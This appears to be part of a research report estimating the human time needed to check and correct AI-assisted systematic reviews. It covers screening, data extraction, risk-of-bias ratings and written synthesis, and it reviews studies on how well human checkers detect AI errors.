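Reviewers also rate how certain they are about the combined evidence for each outcome, usually with a system called GRADE. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and can drop to "moderate", "low" or "very low". Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecise results, evidence that only indirectly addresses the question, or signs that some studies were never published.

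Nobody appears to have compared how long it takes to check an AI's GRADE ratings with how long it takes to make them by hand. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a scoping review, reports that a tool called EvidenceGRADEr had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.74 overall and 0.78 for risk of bias, but only 0.31 for inconsistency. These scores suggest that a checker would have plenty to correct, but they don't measure how long checking would take.

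The time probably depends on what the checker already knows about the review. She can check a rating for imprecision from the pooled result and its confidence interval, which might take a minute. To check the rating for risk of bias, she needs to know which trials had problems and how much they contributed to the result. A reviewer who assessed those trials herself could do this quickly, but one who only glanced at the AI's ratings would have to reread them first.

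## How long does it take to check and repair an AI-written synthesis?

A checker can recompute a pooled result in seconds once the data are correct. It takes much longer to judge whether the review pooled the right results and to trace each claim in the prose back to the studies behind it.

Most of the available timings are for writing prose. In six comparisons on four topics, all with tools from 2023 or early 2024, drafting with AI and then repairing the text took between 0.46 and 2.36 times as long as writing without AI. In three of the six, the ratio was about 0.9.

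### Pooled results

Suppose three trials compare a treatment with a placebo on a symptom scale, where a negative difference favours the treatment. (All the figures are invented.) Trial A finds a difference of −2.0 points with a standard error of 1.0, trial B finds −1.0 with a standard error of 0.5, and trial C finds −4.0 with a standard error of 1.0. The simplest way to pool them weights each trial by one over its squared standard error, which gives weights of 1, 4 and 1:

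$$\frac{1(-2.0) + 4(-1.0) + 1(-4.0)}{1 + 4 + 1} = -1.67$$

Statistical software recalculates a meta-analysis instantly. If the AI system supplies its data file and script, the checker only has to rerun them, but if it supplies only a finished table, she has to type in the numbers first. For 20 trials with a mean, a standard deviation and a sample size in each of two arms, that is 120 numbers, which take ten minutes to enter at five seconds each.

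Recomputing the result doesn't show whether those three trials belonged together. If trial C measured symptoms at three months and the other two at six, a reviewer might leave it out, and the pooled difference would shrink to −1.20. If she kept all three but used a random-effects model, which allows for real differences between trials and gives small trials more weight, the difference would be −2.19. All three answers are arithmetically correct. If patients only notice a change of 1.5 points or more, the choice also affects whether the treatment looks worthwhile.

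Each trial may have many results that could go into the same pooled estimate. One that measures symptoms at three time points on two scales, and analyses both everyone randomised and only those who finished, has 12. The checker needs to know which one the review's protocol asked for and whether each trial reported it. This is quick if the protocol is specific. If it isn't, she has to make the choice herself before she can judge whether the AI's was reasonable, so checking that choice takes about as long as making it from scratch. Published timings for this kind of check are hard to find.

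### A comparison for the UK government

The Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation that began as a UK government unit, timed a whole prose review. Between January and March 2024, two of its junior researchers separately reviewed how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*). Both used the same briefing, search terms and inclusion criteria. One worked without AI. The other used Elicit and Consensus to find papers, Claude 2 to screen and summarise them, and Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4 to help write the report.

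| Phase | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for candidate papers | 23 | 16 | −7 | 0.70 |
| Selection | 10 | 14 | +4 | 1.40 |
| Analysis of each paper | 34 | 15 | −19 | 0.44 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 | −14 | 0.57 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 | +8.75 | 1.48 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 | −27.25 | 0.77 |

AI saved 40 hours in scanning, analysis and synthesis, but selection and revisions took 12.75 hours longer than they did by hand, which offset about a third of the saving.

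Selection took longer with AI because the researcher using it had read less during scanning. The researcher working by hand often had to open a paper during scanning to see whether it was relevant, and so already knew the candidates before selection began. That researcher cut 77 papers to 20 in 10 hours, or about 8 minutes per paper. The researcher using AI took 14 hours to cut 35 papers to 22, or 24 minutes per paper. Scanning and selection together took 33 hours by hand and 30 hours with AI, including 4 hours spent choosing AI tools.

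The AI-assisted draft was ready sooner, but the government departments that had commissioned the work thought it was weaker. AI saved 14 hours in the synthesis phase, but revisions took longer, which reduced the overall saving to just over five hours. Synthesis and revisions together took 45.5 hours with AI and 50.75 by hand, a ratio of 0.90.

Senior staff who read both drafts found the AI-assisted draft repetitive and stilted, and one reader compared it to an "undergrad essay". They also said it presented its insights in isolation, while the other draft explained how the studies' conclusions related to each other. Egan and colleagues link this difference to the longer time the unaided researcher had spent analysing the papers. If they are right, some of the 27 hours of revision went into analysis that the unaided researcher had done earlier.

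The work also included checking for factual errors. Claude once reported that a study didn't cover the UK, when a footnote showed that it did. It made subtler mistakes when it drafted text from many summaries at once, which is the main task in synthesis. Egan and colleagues considered many of these errors minor and quick to check.

The recorded hours don't separate prompting, checking and rewriting, so none of the ratios in the table measures checking alone. The two researchers recorded the hours, which probably leave out the time senior staff spent reading the drafts. Those staff seem to have known which draft was AI-assisted, and several were more suspicious of it, which may have led them to ask for more changes.

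The comparison involved only one pair of researchers, and Egan and colleagues describe it as effectively a case study. Two people can differ in speed without any AI. In the risk-of-bias study of TRoB-1, one manual reviewer took 13% less time than the other on the same trials, so a good deal of the 23% difference here could come from the researchers themselves. This was also a rapid review, without the exhaustive search of a systematic review, and the two final reports shared only four references. The tools are now old too. The senior readers partly blamed the disconnected insights on how little text the AI could hold in memory, and current models can take in 20 papers at once.

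### Repairing AI-written review articles

A set of experiments at Indiana University separated fact-checking from editing (Kacena, Plotkin and Fehrenbacher, 2024, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Scientific Review Articles*). For each of three topics in bone research, the team planned to write one article by hand, one with ChatGPT alone, and one with ChatGPT working from papers and an outline that people had prepared. They used GPT-4 between April and August 2023, tracked their time with an app, and edited the articles until they were fit to publish. These were narrative reviews, which summarise a field without the fixed methods of a systematic review.

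*Use of AI Language Engine ChatGPT 4.0 to Write a Scientific Review* (Margetts, Karnik and colleagues, 2024) gives the hours for Alzheimer's disease, *Using AI to Write a Review Article* (Nazzal, Morris and colleagues, 2024) gives them for fracture healing, and *The Utility of AI in Writing a Scientific Review Article* (Awosanya, Harris and colleagues, 2024) gives them for COVID-19. The next table shows the total hours for writing, fact-checking and editing, excluding the literature search and other preparation. The ratios to writing by hand are in brackets.

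| Topic | By hand | ChatGPT with supplied papers | ChatGPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease and bone | 62.1 | 43.7 (0.70) | 28.3 (0.46) |
| Nerves and fracture healing | 116.5 | 103.3 (0.89) | 104.1 (0.89) |
| COVID-19 and bone | 67.1 | 158.2 (2.36) | abandoned |

When ChatGPT wrote the first draft alone, people spent much more time checking and editing the draft than producing it. The draft on Alzheimer's disease took 1.7 hours of human time to produce, compared with 29.25 hours for a draft written by hand. Checking and editing it took another 26.6 hours. On fracture healing, people spent 10.8 hours producing the draft and 93.3 hours checking and editing it.

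The ratio of 2.36 for COVID-19 probably reflects differences in the writers' experience as much as the use of ChatGPT. A senior postdoctoral researcher led the manual article, while a medical student with one previous first-author paper led the AI-assisted one. Editing took 128 hours for the student's article and 54 for the other. Experience favored ChatGPT in the Alzheimer's article with the lowest ratio, because an experienced faculty member produced the ChatGPT draft and medical students wrote the other two. The fracture-healing ratios of 0.89 are close to the 0.90 from the UK comparison, but with so few articles this could easily be a coincidence.

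### Checking the citations

The same experiments provide some of the few timings for checking whether cited papers support the text. Dividing the fact-checking hours by the number of references in each first draft gives a rough time per reference.

| Draft | References | Hours of fact-checking | Minutes per reference | References with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone, fracture healing | 55 | 27.1 | 29.6 | 78% |
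| ChatGPT alone, COVID-19 | 113 | 28.4 | 15.1 | 71% |
| ChatGPT alone, Alzheimer's disease | 43 | 8.4 | 11.7 | 44% |
| Supplied papers, COVID-19 | 89 | 11.0 | 7.4 | 20% |
| Supplied papers, Alzheimer's disease | 70 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 9% |
| Supplied papers, fracture healing | 176 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 14% |

Fact-checking took longest per reference in the drafts with the most errors. Part of the reason is probably that the authors had to find each bad reference and then search for a paper that did support the sentence. The 2.5 minutes per reference for fracture healing looks low partly because Nazzal and colleagues counted every citation in the text, so the same paper could count several times. All the errors they recorded in that draft were passages that ChatGPT had copied too closely from a source.

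Invented references have become less of a problem since 2023. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites two tests by one group of researchers. In the first, two-thirds of the papers that ChatGPT listed didn't exist. Two years later, the group found ChatGPT's Deep Research tool very effective at identifying real and influential papers. The drafts based on supplied papers are therefore a better guide to the remaining work, since those papers existed and the checking was mainly about whether ChatGPT had described them correctly. Checking 150 citations at 2.5 to 7.4 minutes each would take 6 to 19 hours.

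Checkers can also disagree about what a source supports. For *VeriTrail* (2025), five people judged whether sets of nine or ten articles supported particular claims. Their agreement was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *VERISCORE* (2024) examines nine claims on which people disagreed and identifies four causes. These were misreadings, different interpretations of wording (such as "can" in the claim and "could" in the source), long and complex claims, and evidence that supported a claim only through an extra step of reasoning. Sentences in a synthesis are often long and rest on indirect evidence, so a reliable check may need two people and time to settle their differences.

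### Have newer tools closed the gap?

The 2026 evaluations still find problems with the writing, but they don't measure how long repairs take. Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, used OpenAI models to repeat two published reviews on liver disease. The models found 93% and 86% of the relevant records during screening, and the runs took three and two hours. Zou and colleagues estimated that manual screening would take 62 and 30 hours, but those estimates seem to include duplicate records. At the same speed per record, screening only the unique records would have taken about 41 and 24 hours. The three and two hours cover only processing time, and people still had to decide on every record the model included or found ambiguous.

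The models then wrote ten drafts of each review. A separate model scored the drafts against PRISMA 2020, a checklist of what a systematic review should report. Its scores agreed closely with a human reviewer's on the ten drafts that both assessed. Introductions scored 91% on average. Results sections scored 68% and 75%, and discussion sections 52% and 65%. The results sections contained wrong sample sizes, effect estimates and confidence intervals, left out key outcomes, and in several cases reported findings that didn't exist. Software that prepared the tables and figures before the model read them made no difference.

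These errors would probably take longer to repair than the same errors in an extraction form. A wrong effect estimate in the results may also appear in the abstract, and the discussion may contain a paragraph explaining it. Correcting the number takes seconds, but someone then has to find every sentence that depends on it and decide whether the argument still holds. Zou and colleagues warn that the discussion sections often drew on the flawed results. They didn't test the most capable public models, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

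Avis and colleagues tested three kinds of AI tool on 19 research products for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, mostly rapid reviews with six days of research time each. Ten researchers took part between October 2024 and April 2025. They rated the tools but didn't report hours. Their comments on speed were positive for 44% of the products, negative for 6% and mixed for the rest. Their comments on whether they could trace and confirm the tools' output were positive for 33% and negative for 22%.

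Those ratings provide little evidence about AI-written synthesis, because the researchers were told not to use AI to generate text for the reviews. They found the tools most useful for getting to know a topic at the start, and less useful for writing or judging the quality of sources.

### Why prose takes longer to check than a table

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured how checking time changes as an answer moves further from its sources' wording. They had GPT-4 write answers made mostly of quotations, then paraphrase them, condense them, and rewrite them with extra information. People rated the freer answers as up to 200% more useful but took up to three times as long to verify the cited information, and the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%. To check a rewritten sentence, a reader has to decide whether it means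 the same thing as the source and make sure that it isn't out of context, which is all a quotation requires.

A synthesis condenses the findings of many papers into a few pages, so checking one sentence can take much longer than reading it. An invented example, from a review of ten trials, is "Most trials found less pain at six months, and side effects were rare." Checking this against the papers means finding the direction of the effect, the time point and the side effects for each trial, or 30 items in total. Finding and comparing an entry takes an estimated 23 seconds, based on the ExaCT study, so the check would take 11.5 minutes for a sentence that can be read in a few seconds.

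A table of the same 30 items would take as long to check against the papers, but the checker could see which items it contained. If four trials hadn't reported side effects, the table would have four blanks. The sentence would read the same with or without those four results, or even if it left out a trial altogether. To find the gap, the checker has to rebuild the table from the papers.

An AI-written synthesis can also hide disagreement between studies. In the COVID-19 article, one animal study had different results from the others. ChatGPT couldn't explain the difference, and Awosanya and colleagues found that it had misreported the study as agreeing with the rest. A reader checking the paragraph for plausibility would have seen consistent findings and had no reason to open that paper.

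Asking another AI system whether a claim is true is quicker but risky. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims faster with an AI-written explanation than with retrieved passages. When the explanation was wrong, these people were less accurate than people who had no help.

### Checking prose against a finished table

Prose is much faster to check if the team already has a table it trusts. With the 30 items in front of her, the checker needs perhaps a minute to count how many trials found less pain and see which ones didn't report side effects. *Scrutinizer* (2020) describes a tool that helps people check the claims in a report against a database. In 20 minutes, experts checked an average of 7 claims with their usual spreadsheets and databases and 23 with the tool. That works out to 2.9 minutes per claim without the tool and 52 seconds with it,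 including claims the experts judged wrongly. Claims that combined more pieces of data took longer.

In the two-year research programme described in *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, an AI system wrote nine review narratives, each summarising a table of results. The programme estimates that writing such a narrative by hand takes 8 hours, and that an expert takes 2 hours 15 minutes to check and correct the AI's version, a ratio of 0.28. Preparing the table and the prompt, and formatting the output, took another 45 minutes. If people did all of that work, the ratio rises to 0.38. These times are approximate because they are round figures from internal records.

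This ratio is far lower than the 0.9 from the UK comparison, probably because the expert could compare the text with one table instead of many papers. But the table has to be right first. If it gives the six-month sample size as 120 instead of 93, a narrative that matches the table will repeat the error, and comparing the two won't reveal it. The largest table in the programme covered 100 studies. Sercombe and colleagues found that checking extracted data took 13 minutes per study. At that rate, checking the largest table would take nearly 22 hours, about ten times as long as checking the narrative.

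## Do savings on single stages survive in the whole review?

A low checking ratio at one stage saves only part of that stage's hours, and setting up the tools takes time too. In the illustrative model below, a review that takes 100 hours by hand takes about 68 with AI, even though screening and data extraction take at most 40% as long. Direct evidence on whole reviews is scarce, and the main study, from Norway, was too small to show whether AI saved any time.

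### What published savings measure

Summaries of the published savings are more favourable. *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?* (Abogunrin, Muir and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 studies from 2012 to November 2023. Nineteen of them reported time, and 17 of those reported a saving of more than half. The remaining six studies reported only reductions in the number of records to read. The paper's authors work for the drug company Roche and the consultancy Cytel.

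Their results table lists the hours and percentages saved but not the time people spent checking, which appears only in a footnote about a study of 487 records. In that study, AI saved 3.3 hours of screening, or 40% to 50%, but people needed two extra hours to cross-check exclusions and decide on unclear records. If the 3.3 hours don't already account for this, the real saving was 1.3 hours, or 16% to 20%.

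Some of the largest reported savings leave almost no time for checking. One study reported that AI saved 264.5 hours, or 99.6%, on a limited extraction task with 1,595 references. That leaves about 64 minutes for all other work, including any checking, or 2.4 seconds per reference. Two other studies reported repeating a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once, one in two minutes and the other in ten. Abogunrin and colleagues warn that the two-minute study may overstate the gain because it leaves out the time needed to prepare the data and train the tool. They also cite two studies that counted that time and still found savings of 70% and 72% in screening, although Abogunrin led one of them.

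The summary also contains an extraction error. It lists the ExaCT study under abstract screening, although ExaCT extracts data, and puts the saving from replacing a reviewer with the tool at 24.4 hours. The study's own totals give a saving of 14.4 hours. One person extracted the data for the summary and another validated them.

*How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?*, a 2025 conference abstract by Bobrowska, Murton and colleagues, covers 56 studies, of which 45 were about screening titles and abstracts and only two were about data extraction. The median time saving was 60%, based on just eight data points. The median saving in "workload" was 65%, based on another 25. Bobrowska and colleagues don't report how many of the studies timed a person checking the AI's output.

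Their figures suggest that few did. The median saving was 0.017 hours, or about a minute, per study, which probably means per record screened. Abogunrin and colleagues put the average time for a person to screen a record at 60 seconds, so a typical evaluation seems to have counted all of a person's screening time as saved, as if nobody looked at the record afterwards. The comparison is rough because screening speeds vary a lot. The reviewer in the dementia study took 14.6 seconds per record.

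Companies also quote savings for the whole process. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* cites an independent evaluation in which the company's full AI workflow saved about 85% of the time, with recall of at least 90%. The company doesn't say whether the 85% accounts for time spent checking the output. Its platform doesn't draft the text of the review, so the figure presumably excludes the time spent writing it.

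### Can a half-right extraction save labour?

A dispute in the journal *Environmental Evidence* shows how easily a test of accuracy can become a claim about labour. *Assessing the effectiveness of ontology-grounded AI term extraction using OntoGPT* (Hodgson, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that uses a language model (GPT-4o) to extract terms from a paper and then matches them to published scientific vocabularies. The tool extracted 11 fields from 80 articles on restoring coastal wetlands. Its average precision was 58% and its average recall was 57%, measured against extractions made by people.

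Hodgson and colleagues didn't measure how long anyone took, but they conclude in their abstract that the results "highlight the potential for LLMs to save some labour". They also say that language models can't replace human reviewers, and in the paper they limit the possible time savings to the simpler fields.

Grainger, Savilaakso and colleagues (2026), in *Automation is not evidence of efficiency*, object that a tool with precision and recall of 50% to 60% shifts human effort to verifying, correcting and reconstructing the data rather than avoiding it. In their view, most of the labour in extraction is interpreting a paper and checking for consistency, with only a small part spent copying out the answer. They would accept a claim of saved labour only if somebody had measured the time spent on verification and correction, and the total human effort. Hodgson and colleagues don't appear to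 have published a reply.

The tool did worse than 50% to 60% on the fields that Grainger and colleagues name. Its recall was 33% for restoration actions, 33% for response variables (what each study measured to judge the restoration) and 24% for sampling and monitoring methods. These figures probably understate its performance, because Hodgson and colleagues matched single words and counted very few synonyms. People who compared the two extractions directly found the response variables completely different in only one of the 80 articles. But the two versions fully agreed in only 21, so a checker would probably have had something to add or correct in most of the other 58.

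ExaCT's timings give a rough idea of how much labour a tool like OntoGPT could save. Across all 11 fields, 49% of OntoGPT's answers fully agreed with the human version. ExaCT also got about half of its answers fully right, and checking them took 84% as long as extracting the data by hand. If the same holds for wetland studies, Grainger and colleagues are right that most of the effort would remain, but the tool would still save a little. The comparison is inconclusive because the forms and papers were very different.

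Hodgson and colleagues suggest giving the tool only the fields that need no interpretation and leaving the rest to people. The two fields with the best agreement were geographic coordinates (94%) and ecosystem type (79%), but together they made up only 12% of the entries people extracted. The three fields that Grainger and colleagues named made up 46%. Even if the tool handled coordinates and ecosystem types perfectly, it would save at most about 12% of the extraction time, and probably less, because those entries are among the quickest to extract by hand.

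Grainger and colleagues support their objection with RAISE, a set of recommendations on responsible AI use in evidence synthesis. Under RAISE, as they quote it, claims about efficiency or saved labour should rest on evidence, not just on a tool having automated a task. By that standard, Hodgson and colleagues' results support claims about accuracy, but a claim about labour would require comparing human hours with and without the tool.

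Few studies could meet that standard. According to Cochrane's slides *A global challenge and introducing RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis)*, the group behind RAISE had meant to advise reviewers on which tools to use and when, but found too little evidence.

### Whole reviews in Norway

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health records how many hours its staff spend on each review, so reviews done with and without AI can be compared directly. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Improve Evidence Synthesis Production Efficiency* (Rose, Meneses‐Echavez and colleagues, 2025) covers 39 reviews that outside bodies or the institute itself commissioned between August 2020 and January 2023. Teams used AI in 27 of them. The tools were older than today's language models. Nearly all these teams used them to rank records for screening, and no team used automated data extraction.

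In 2021, the institute had reported that such tools saved 60% to 90% of the time spent on screening. But finished reviews that used AI in the way the institute's specialists recommended took 667 person-hours on average, compared with 291 for reviews without AI. Both groups took about the same number of weeks (27.6 with AI and 28.2 without).

The averages don't show that AI more than doubled the work, because nobody assigned the tools at random. Rose and colleagues suspect that the reviews without AI were simpler, more urgent or less rigorous. After statistical adjustment, they estimated that recommended AI use multiplied the hours by 3.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 37.95. The true effect could therefore be anything from a saving of nearly two-thirds to about 38 times the hours.

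In the same study, Rose and colleagues also compared all 27 reviews that used AI with the 12 that didn't. The adjusted estimate was 0.65, a saving of 35% (interval 0.22 to 1.93). Adding six reviews changed a large estimated increase into an estimated saving, so neither estimate deserves much weight.

The study would probably have missed a real saving. If screening takes 30% of a review's hours, cutting screening time by 60% to 90% saves 18% to 27% of the total. Rose and colleagues suggest making future studies large enough to detect a 30% reduction, which they think would take a few hundred reviews. Detecting an 18% reduction would take about three times as many.

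They also noticed that some reviewers used AI alongside the manual process instead of in place of it. These reviewers screened a ranked list until it seemed to have no more relevant studies, then screened thousands of the remaining records by hand, so using AI saved them nothing. Six reviews departed from the recommendations in this way or others. The five that were finished took 1,158 hours on average, though again, these may have been larger reviews.

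The reviewers may have had a good reason to continue. Nested Knowledge's summary of RAISE includes a warning that stopping rules for ranked screening are largely overconfident, and that safer methods save less time. The institute's recommended use saved more partly because it accepted more risk of missing a study.

Some teams may also spend the time they save on more work. Rose and colleagues cite a study of COVID-19 reviews in which teams that used AI screened more abstracts per author but finished no sooner. That study didn't adjust for differences between the teams, so teams with more to screen may have been more likely to use AI.

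A better study needs hundreds of reviews, which will be hard to find among published documents. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1* (Baser, 2026) cites an audit of 1,391 documents submitted to agencies that assess health treatments. Only three of them disclosed any use of AI. Cochrane is running its own study, CESAR, of AI tools in real reviews, and published the protocol in April 2026.

### A model of a whole review

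In the absence of good data on whole reviews, a simple model can show how the stage ratios combine. If stage $i$ takes $h_i$ hours by hand and has a checking ratio of $r_i$, and setting up the tools takes $S$ hours, the total with AI is

$$T = S + \sum_i h_i r_i$$

The next table applies this to a review that takes 100 hours by hand. The division into stages and the 10 hours of set-up are invented. The ratios are rounded from those in earlier sections for sampling the discarded records in a review with 95 relevant studies, checking the custom GPT's extractions, using RobotReviewer, and repairing AI-written prose.

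| Stage | Hours by hand | Checking ratio | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 30 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| Data extraction | 30 | 0.36 | 10.8 |
| Risk of bias | 10 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| Synthesis and writing | 30 | 0.90 | 27.0 |
| Set-up | – | – | 10.0 |
| Total | 100 | 0.68 | 67.8 |

The saving is 32%, more than the 23% in the UK comparison. Synthesis and writing take 40% of the hours, up from 30% by hand, because AI has shortened the other stages more.

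If checking extracted data took no human time, the total would fall by only 10.8 hours, to 57. Lowering the ratio for synthesis and writing from 0.9 to 0.5 would save slightly more, 12 hours. Even if screening, extraction and risk-of-bias assessment took no human time, the review would still take 37 hours.

The result depends heavily on the ratios. The total would be 94.8 hours with ratios of 0.78 for screening (from a review with 19 relevant studies), 0.84 for extraction (from ExaCT) and 0.92 for risk of bias (from RobotReviewer's average times). Another five or six hours of set-up would then make the review slower with AI than without it.

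The comparison changes if two people would otherwise screen the records and extract the data. Suppose each would spend 30 hours on those two stages, and one person checking AI output replaces both. The total would then be 56.4 hours, an apparent saving of 43.6, but 30 of the hours saved come from dropping the second person and only 13.6 from using AI.

### Set-up costs and reuse

Ten hours may be too low an estimate of set-up time for a team using a tool for the first time. The team has to choose a tool, learn it, write instructions and test them. The researcher using AI in the UK comparison spent four hours just choosing tools, and Homiar and colleagues took three months to develop their screening prompts. Tools also cost money. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, a 2026 scoping review, found that almost all the tools had paid upgrades or monthly subscriptions.

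Using AI responsibly adds set-up work. According to Thomas and Hair's slides, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, reviewers who use AI for screening, data extraction or quality assessment have to validate it within their own review. If AI drafts text or translates a search query, people have to verify the output itself. Cochrane and three other review organisations take the joint position, based on RAISE, that authors are accountable for the content, methods and findings of their reviews whether or not they use AI (Flemyng, 2025).

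Validating a tool requires human answers to compare its output with. If the review in the model had 40 studies, extracting data from ten of them by hand would take 7.5 of the 30 extraction hours. The team can use those ten extractions in the review, so not all of the 7.5 hours are extra. Thomas and Hair note that reviewers haven't agreed on how well a tool must perform, so the team also has to decide what result would be good enough.

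Small reviews may not save enough time to make up for the set-up. At the ratios in the table, AI saves 0.42 hours for each hour of manual work, so a review that needs 10 hours of set-up saves time overall only if it would take more than about 24 hours by hand. If a team used the same set-up for five reviews of 100 hours each, the average would fall from 67.8 to 59.8 hours per review. It could not fall below 57.8 hours, the time needed for checking and repair.

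Living reviews are well suited to reusing an AI set-up because the question and the extraction form stay much the same, but each update is usually small. The next table assumes that each update would take 10 hours by hand, divided between the stages as before. It also assumes that the team finished the original review without AI, so the time saved on updates alone has to make up for the time spent on set-up.

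| Updates completed | Total hours by hand | With AI, set up once | With AI, plus 2 hours of retesting per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15.8 | 17.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 21.6 | 25.6 |
| 3 | 30 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 50 | 38.9 | 48.9 |
| 12 | 120 | 79.4 | 103.4 |

Without retesting, the team reaches a net saving at the third update. Two hours of retesting at each update delays this to the fifth and reduces the saving after 12 updates from 34% to 14%.

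Some retesting is hard to avoid, because an AI's answers can change even when its instructions don't. When Hodgson and colleagues repeated their extraction after three months, agreement with the old output averaged only 72%. It rose to 90% when they allowed for small differences in wording, so most of the changes were harmless, but someone had to compare the two versions to find that out. In the model, AI saves 4.2 hours on each update before retesting. If retesting takes longer than that, the team loses time on every update and never recovers the time spent on set-up.

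## Do people checking AI output find its errors?

A low checking ratio means little unless we also know what share of errors the check catches, and measurements of that share are hard to find in evidence synthesis. In the closest experiment, which comes from outside this field, people found about 80% of wrongly copied numbers but only 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying a rule.

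### Detection and the checking ratio

Suppose an AI extracts 200 values and gets 18 of them wrong. A check that finds two thirds of the errors leaves 6. A second person who is equally good, and whose misses are unrelated to the first person's, leaves 2, but the checking time doubles. If there are $E$ errors and each check finds a share $d$ of those still present, then $k$ independent checks leave

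$$E(1-d)^k$$

The next table shows how this changes the ratio if each check takes 0.36 times as long as a manual extraction, as it did with the tool Sercombe and colleagues tested.

| Share of errors each check finds | Errors left after one check | Checks needed to leave 6 or fewer | Ratio | Checks needed to leave 2 or fewer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 13.5 | 4 | 1.44 | 8 | 2.88 |
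| 1/2 | 9 | 2 | 0.72 | 4 | 1.44 |
| 2/3 | 6 | 1 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 9/10 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |

The top row is plausible, because a quarter is the rough estimate from the Data Abstraction Assistant trial for experienced people checking a colleague's extraction.

These ratios assume that extraction by hand needs no check. If it also leaves 6 errors, it needs one check to get down to 2. At 100 minutes for extraction by hand and 36 for each check, the total is 136 minutes by hand and 72 minutes for the two checks with AI, so the ratio is 0.53 instead of 0.72.

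Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) report both time and accuracy for 107 trials of complementary medicine. Extraction took 14.7 minutes with a language model's help and 86.9 without, a ratio of 0.17, which is lower than any extraction ratio given earlier. Assessing risk of bias took 5.9 and 10.4 minutes, a ratio of 0.57. The models were at least 95% accurate alone and at least 97% accurate with human help. If those were the exact figures, people removed two of every five errors. At that rate, two checks would reduce 18 errors to about 6 and raise the extraction ratio to 0.34, while three would bring the errors clearly below 6 and raise the ratio to 0.51. But both accuracy figures are minimums, so the true share of errors removed could be quite different.

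### Errors planted in tables of numbers

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers a task much like checking extracted data. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, along with a value for each table "according to the AI", and had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

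Participants caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell of the table, such as one for the wrong year. They caught only 31% of values that broke one of the rules shown on every screen, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company.

These differences make a second check less useful than the formula predicts. Suppose 4 of the 18 errors in the example are wrong digits, 9 are values from the wrong cell and 5 break a rule. At the rates above, the first check leaves about 6 errors, as before. The second leaves 3 instead of 2, and most of those are rule errors, which the second person is as likely to miss as the first. The team needs a third check to get below 2. Each check takes 0.36 times as long as extracting the data by hand, so three checks take slightly longer than manual extraction.

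Checkers can also introduce errors. To see that one of the AI's values was correct, participants had to understand two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% handled that value correctly. If a checker in the example wrongly changed one in 50 of the 182 correct values, she would add nearly 4 errors, leaving about 10 instead of 6.

That table also suggests that excessive trust in AI doesn't explain all the mistakes, because most people overruled a correct AI answer. They seem to have misunderstood the rules. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, since no group extracted the values without an AI suggestion.

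Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.04) between participants' total time and their accuracy. In a statistical model that accounted for other differences, longer times were associated with finding more errors, but also with more false alarms. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Participants who had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one, as a reviewer does, missed more errors.

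The participants were members of the public doing a short task on an unfamiliar subject, so trained reviewers may well do better, particularly when checking against rules they helped write.

Giving the second check to another AI system might save a team time, but in one test a language model caught only 2 of 61 planted errors. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) reports the test, in which researchers put deliberate errors into a human extraction from ten sources for a scoping review and asked the model to review it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates, none of seven wrong descriptions of a study's objective, none of 40 cells with swapped entries and one of four random passages of text. It also cited page numbers in support of many of the wrong entries, which could mislead a person relying on its review. Newer models may do much better, but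 a team would have to test them with planted errors before using them for the second check.

### Anchoring on the answer shown

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. It would make checking less effective than redoing the work independently, even if the checker read the same passages with the same care.

The best evidence from review work concerns screening. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes preregistered experiments in which 977 students, graduates and professionals judged abstracts. The researchers randomly assigned them to see an AI recommendation, an AI disapproval or no AI input. Seeing the AI's verdict consistently made people more likely to agree with it. The researchers also varied the journal's prestige, which had little effect except that people included more irrelevant abstracts when a prestigious journal's name appeared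 with them. People may have deferred to the AI as an authority or anchored on its answer, but either would weaken a check.

This matters most for the records an AI has discarded. In the earlier example with 95 relevant studies, a checker who overlooks 13% of relevant records has to read 45% of the discarded records to show that recall is at least 95%. If knowing that the AI had rejected them made her overlook 30% (an invented figure), she would have to read 56%, or about 5,400 of the 9,700 discarded records.

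It is still unclear whether people who check AI data extraction find its errors. Macnamara (2026) comments on a test in which eight language models took under an hour to do coding that would have taken people an estimated 6,500 hours. She lists AI-induced bias among the subjects that need research and warns that repeatedly revising the prompts might make the coding less independent. For instance, a reviewer who has revised the prompts until the output matches her own reading is likely to approve that reading when she checks it.

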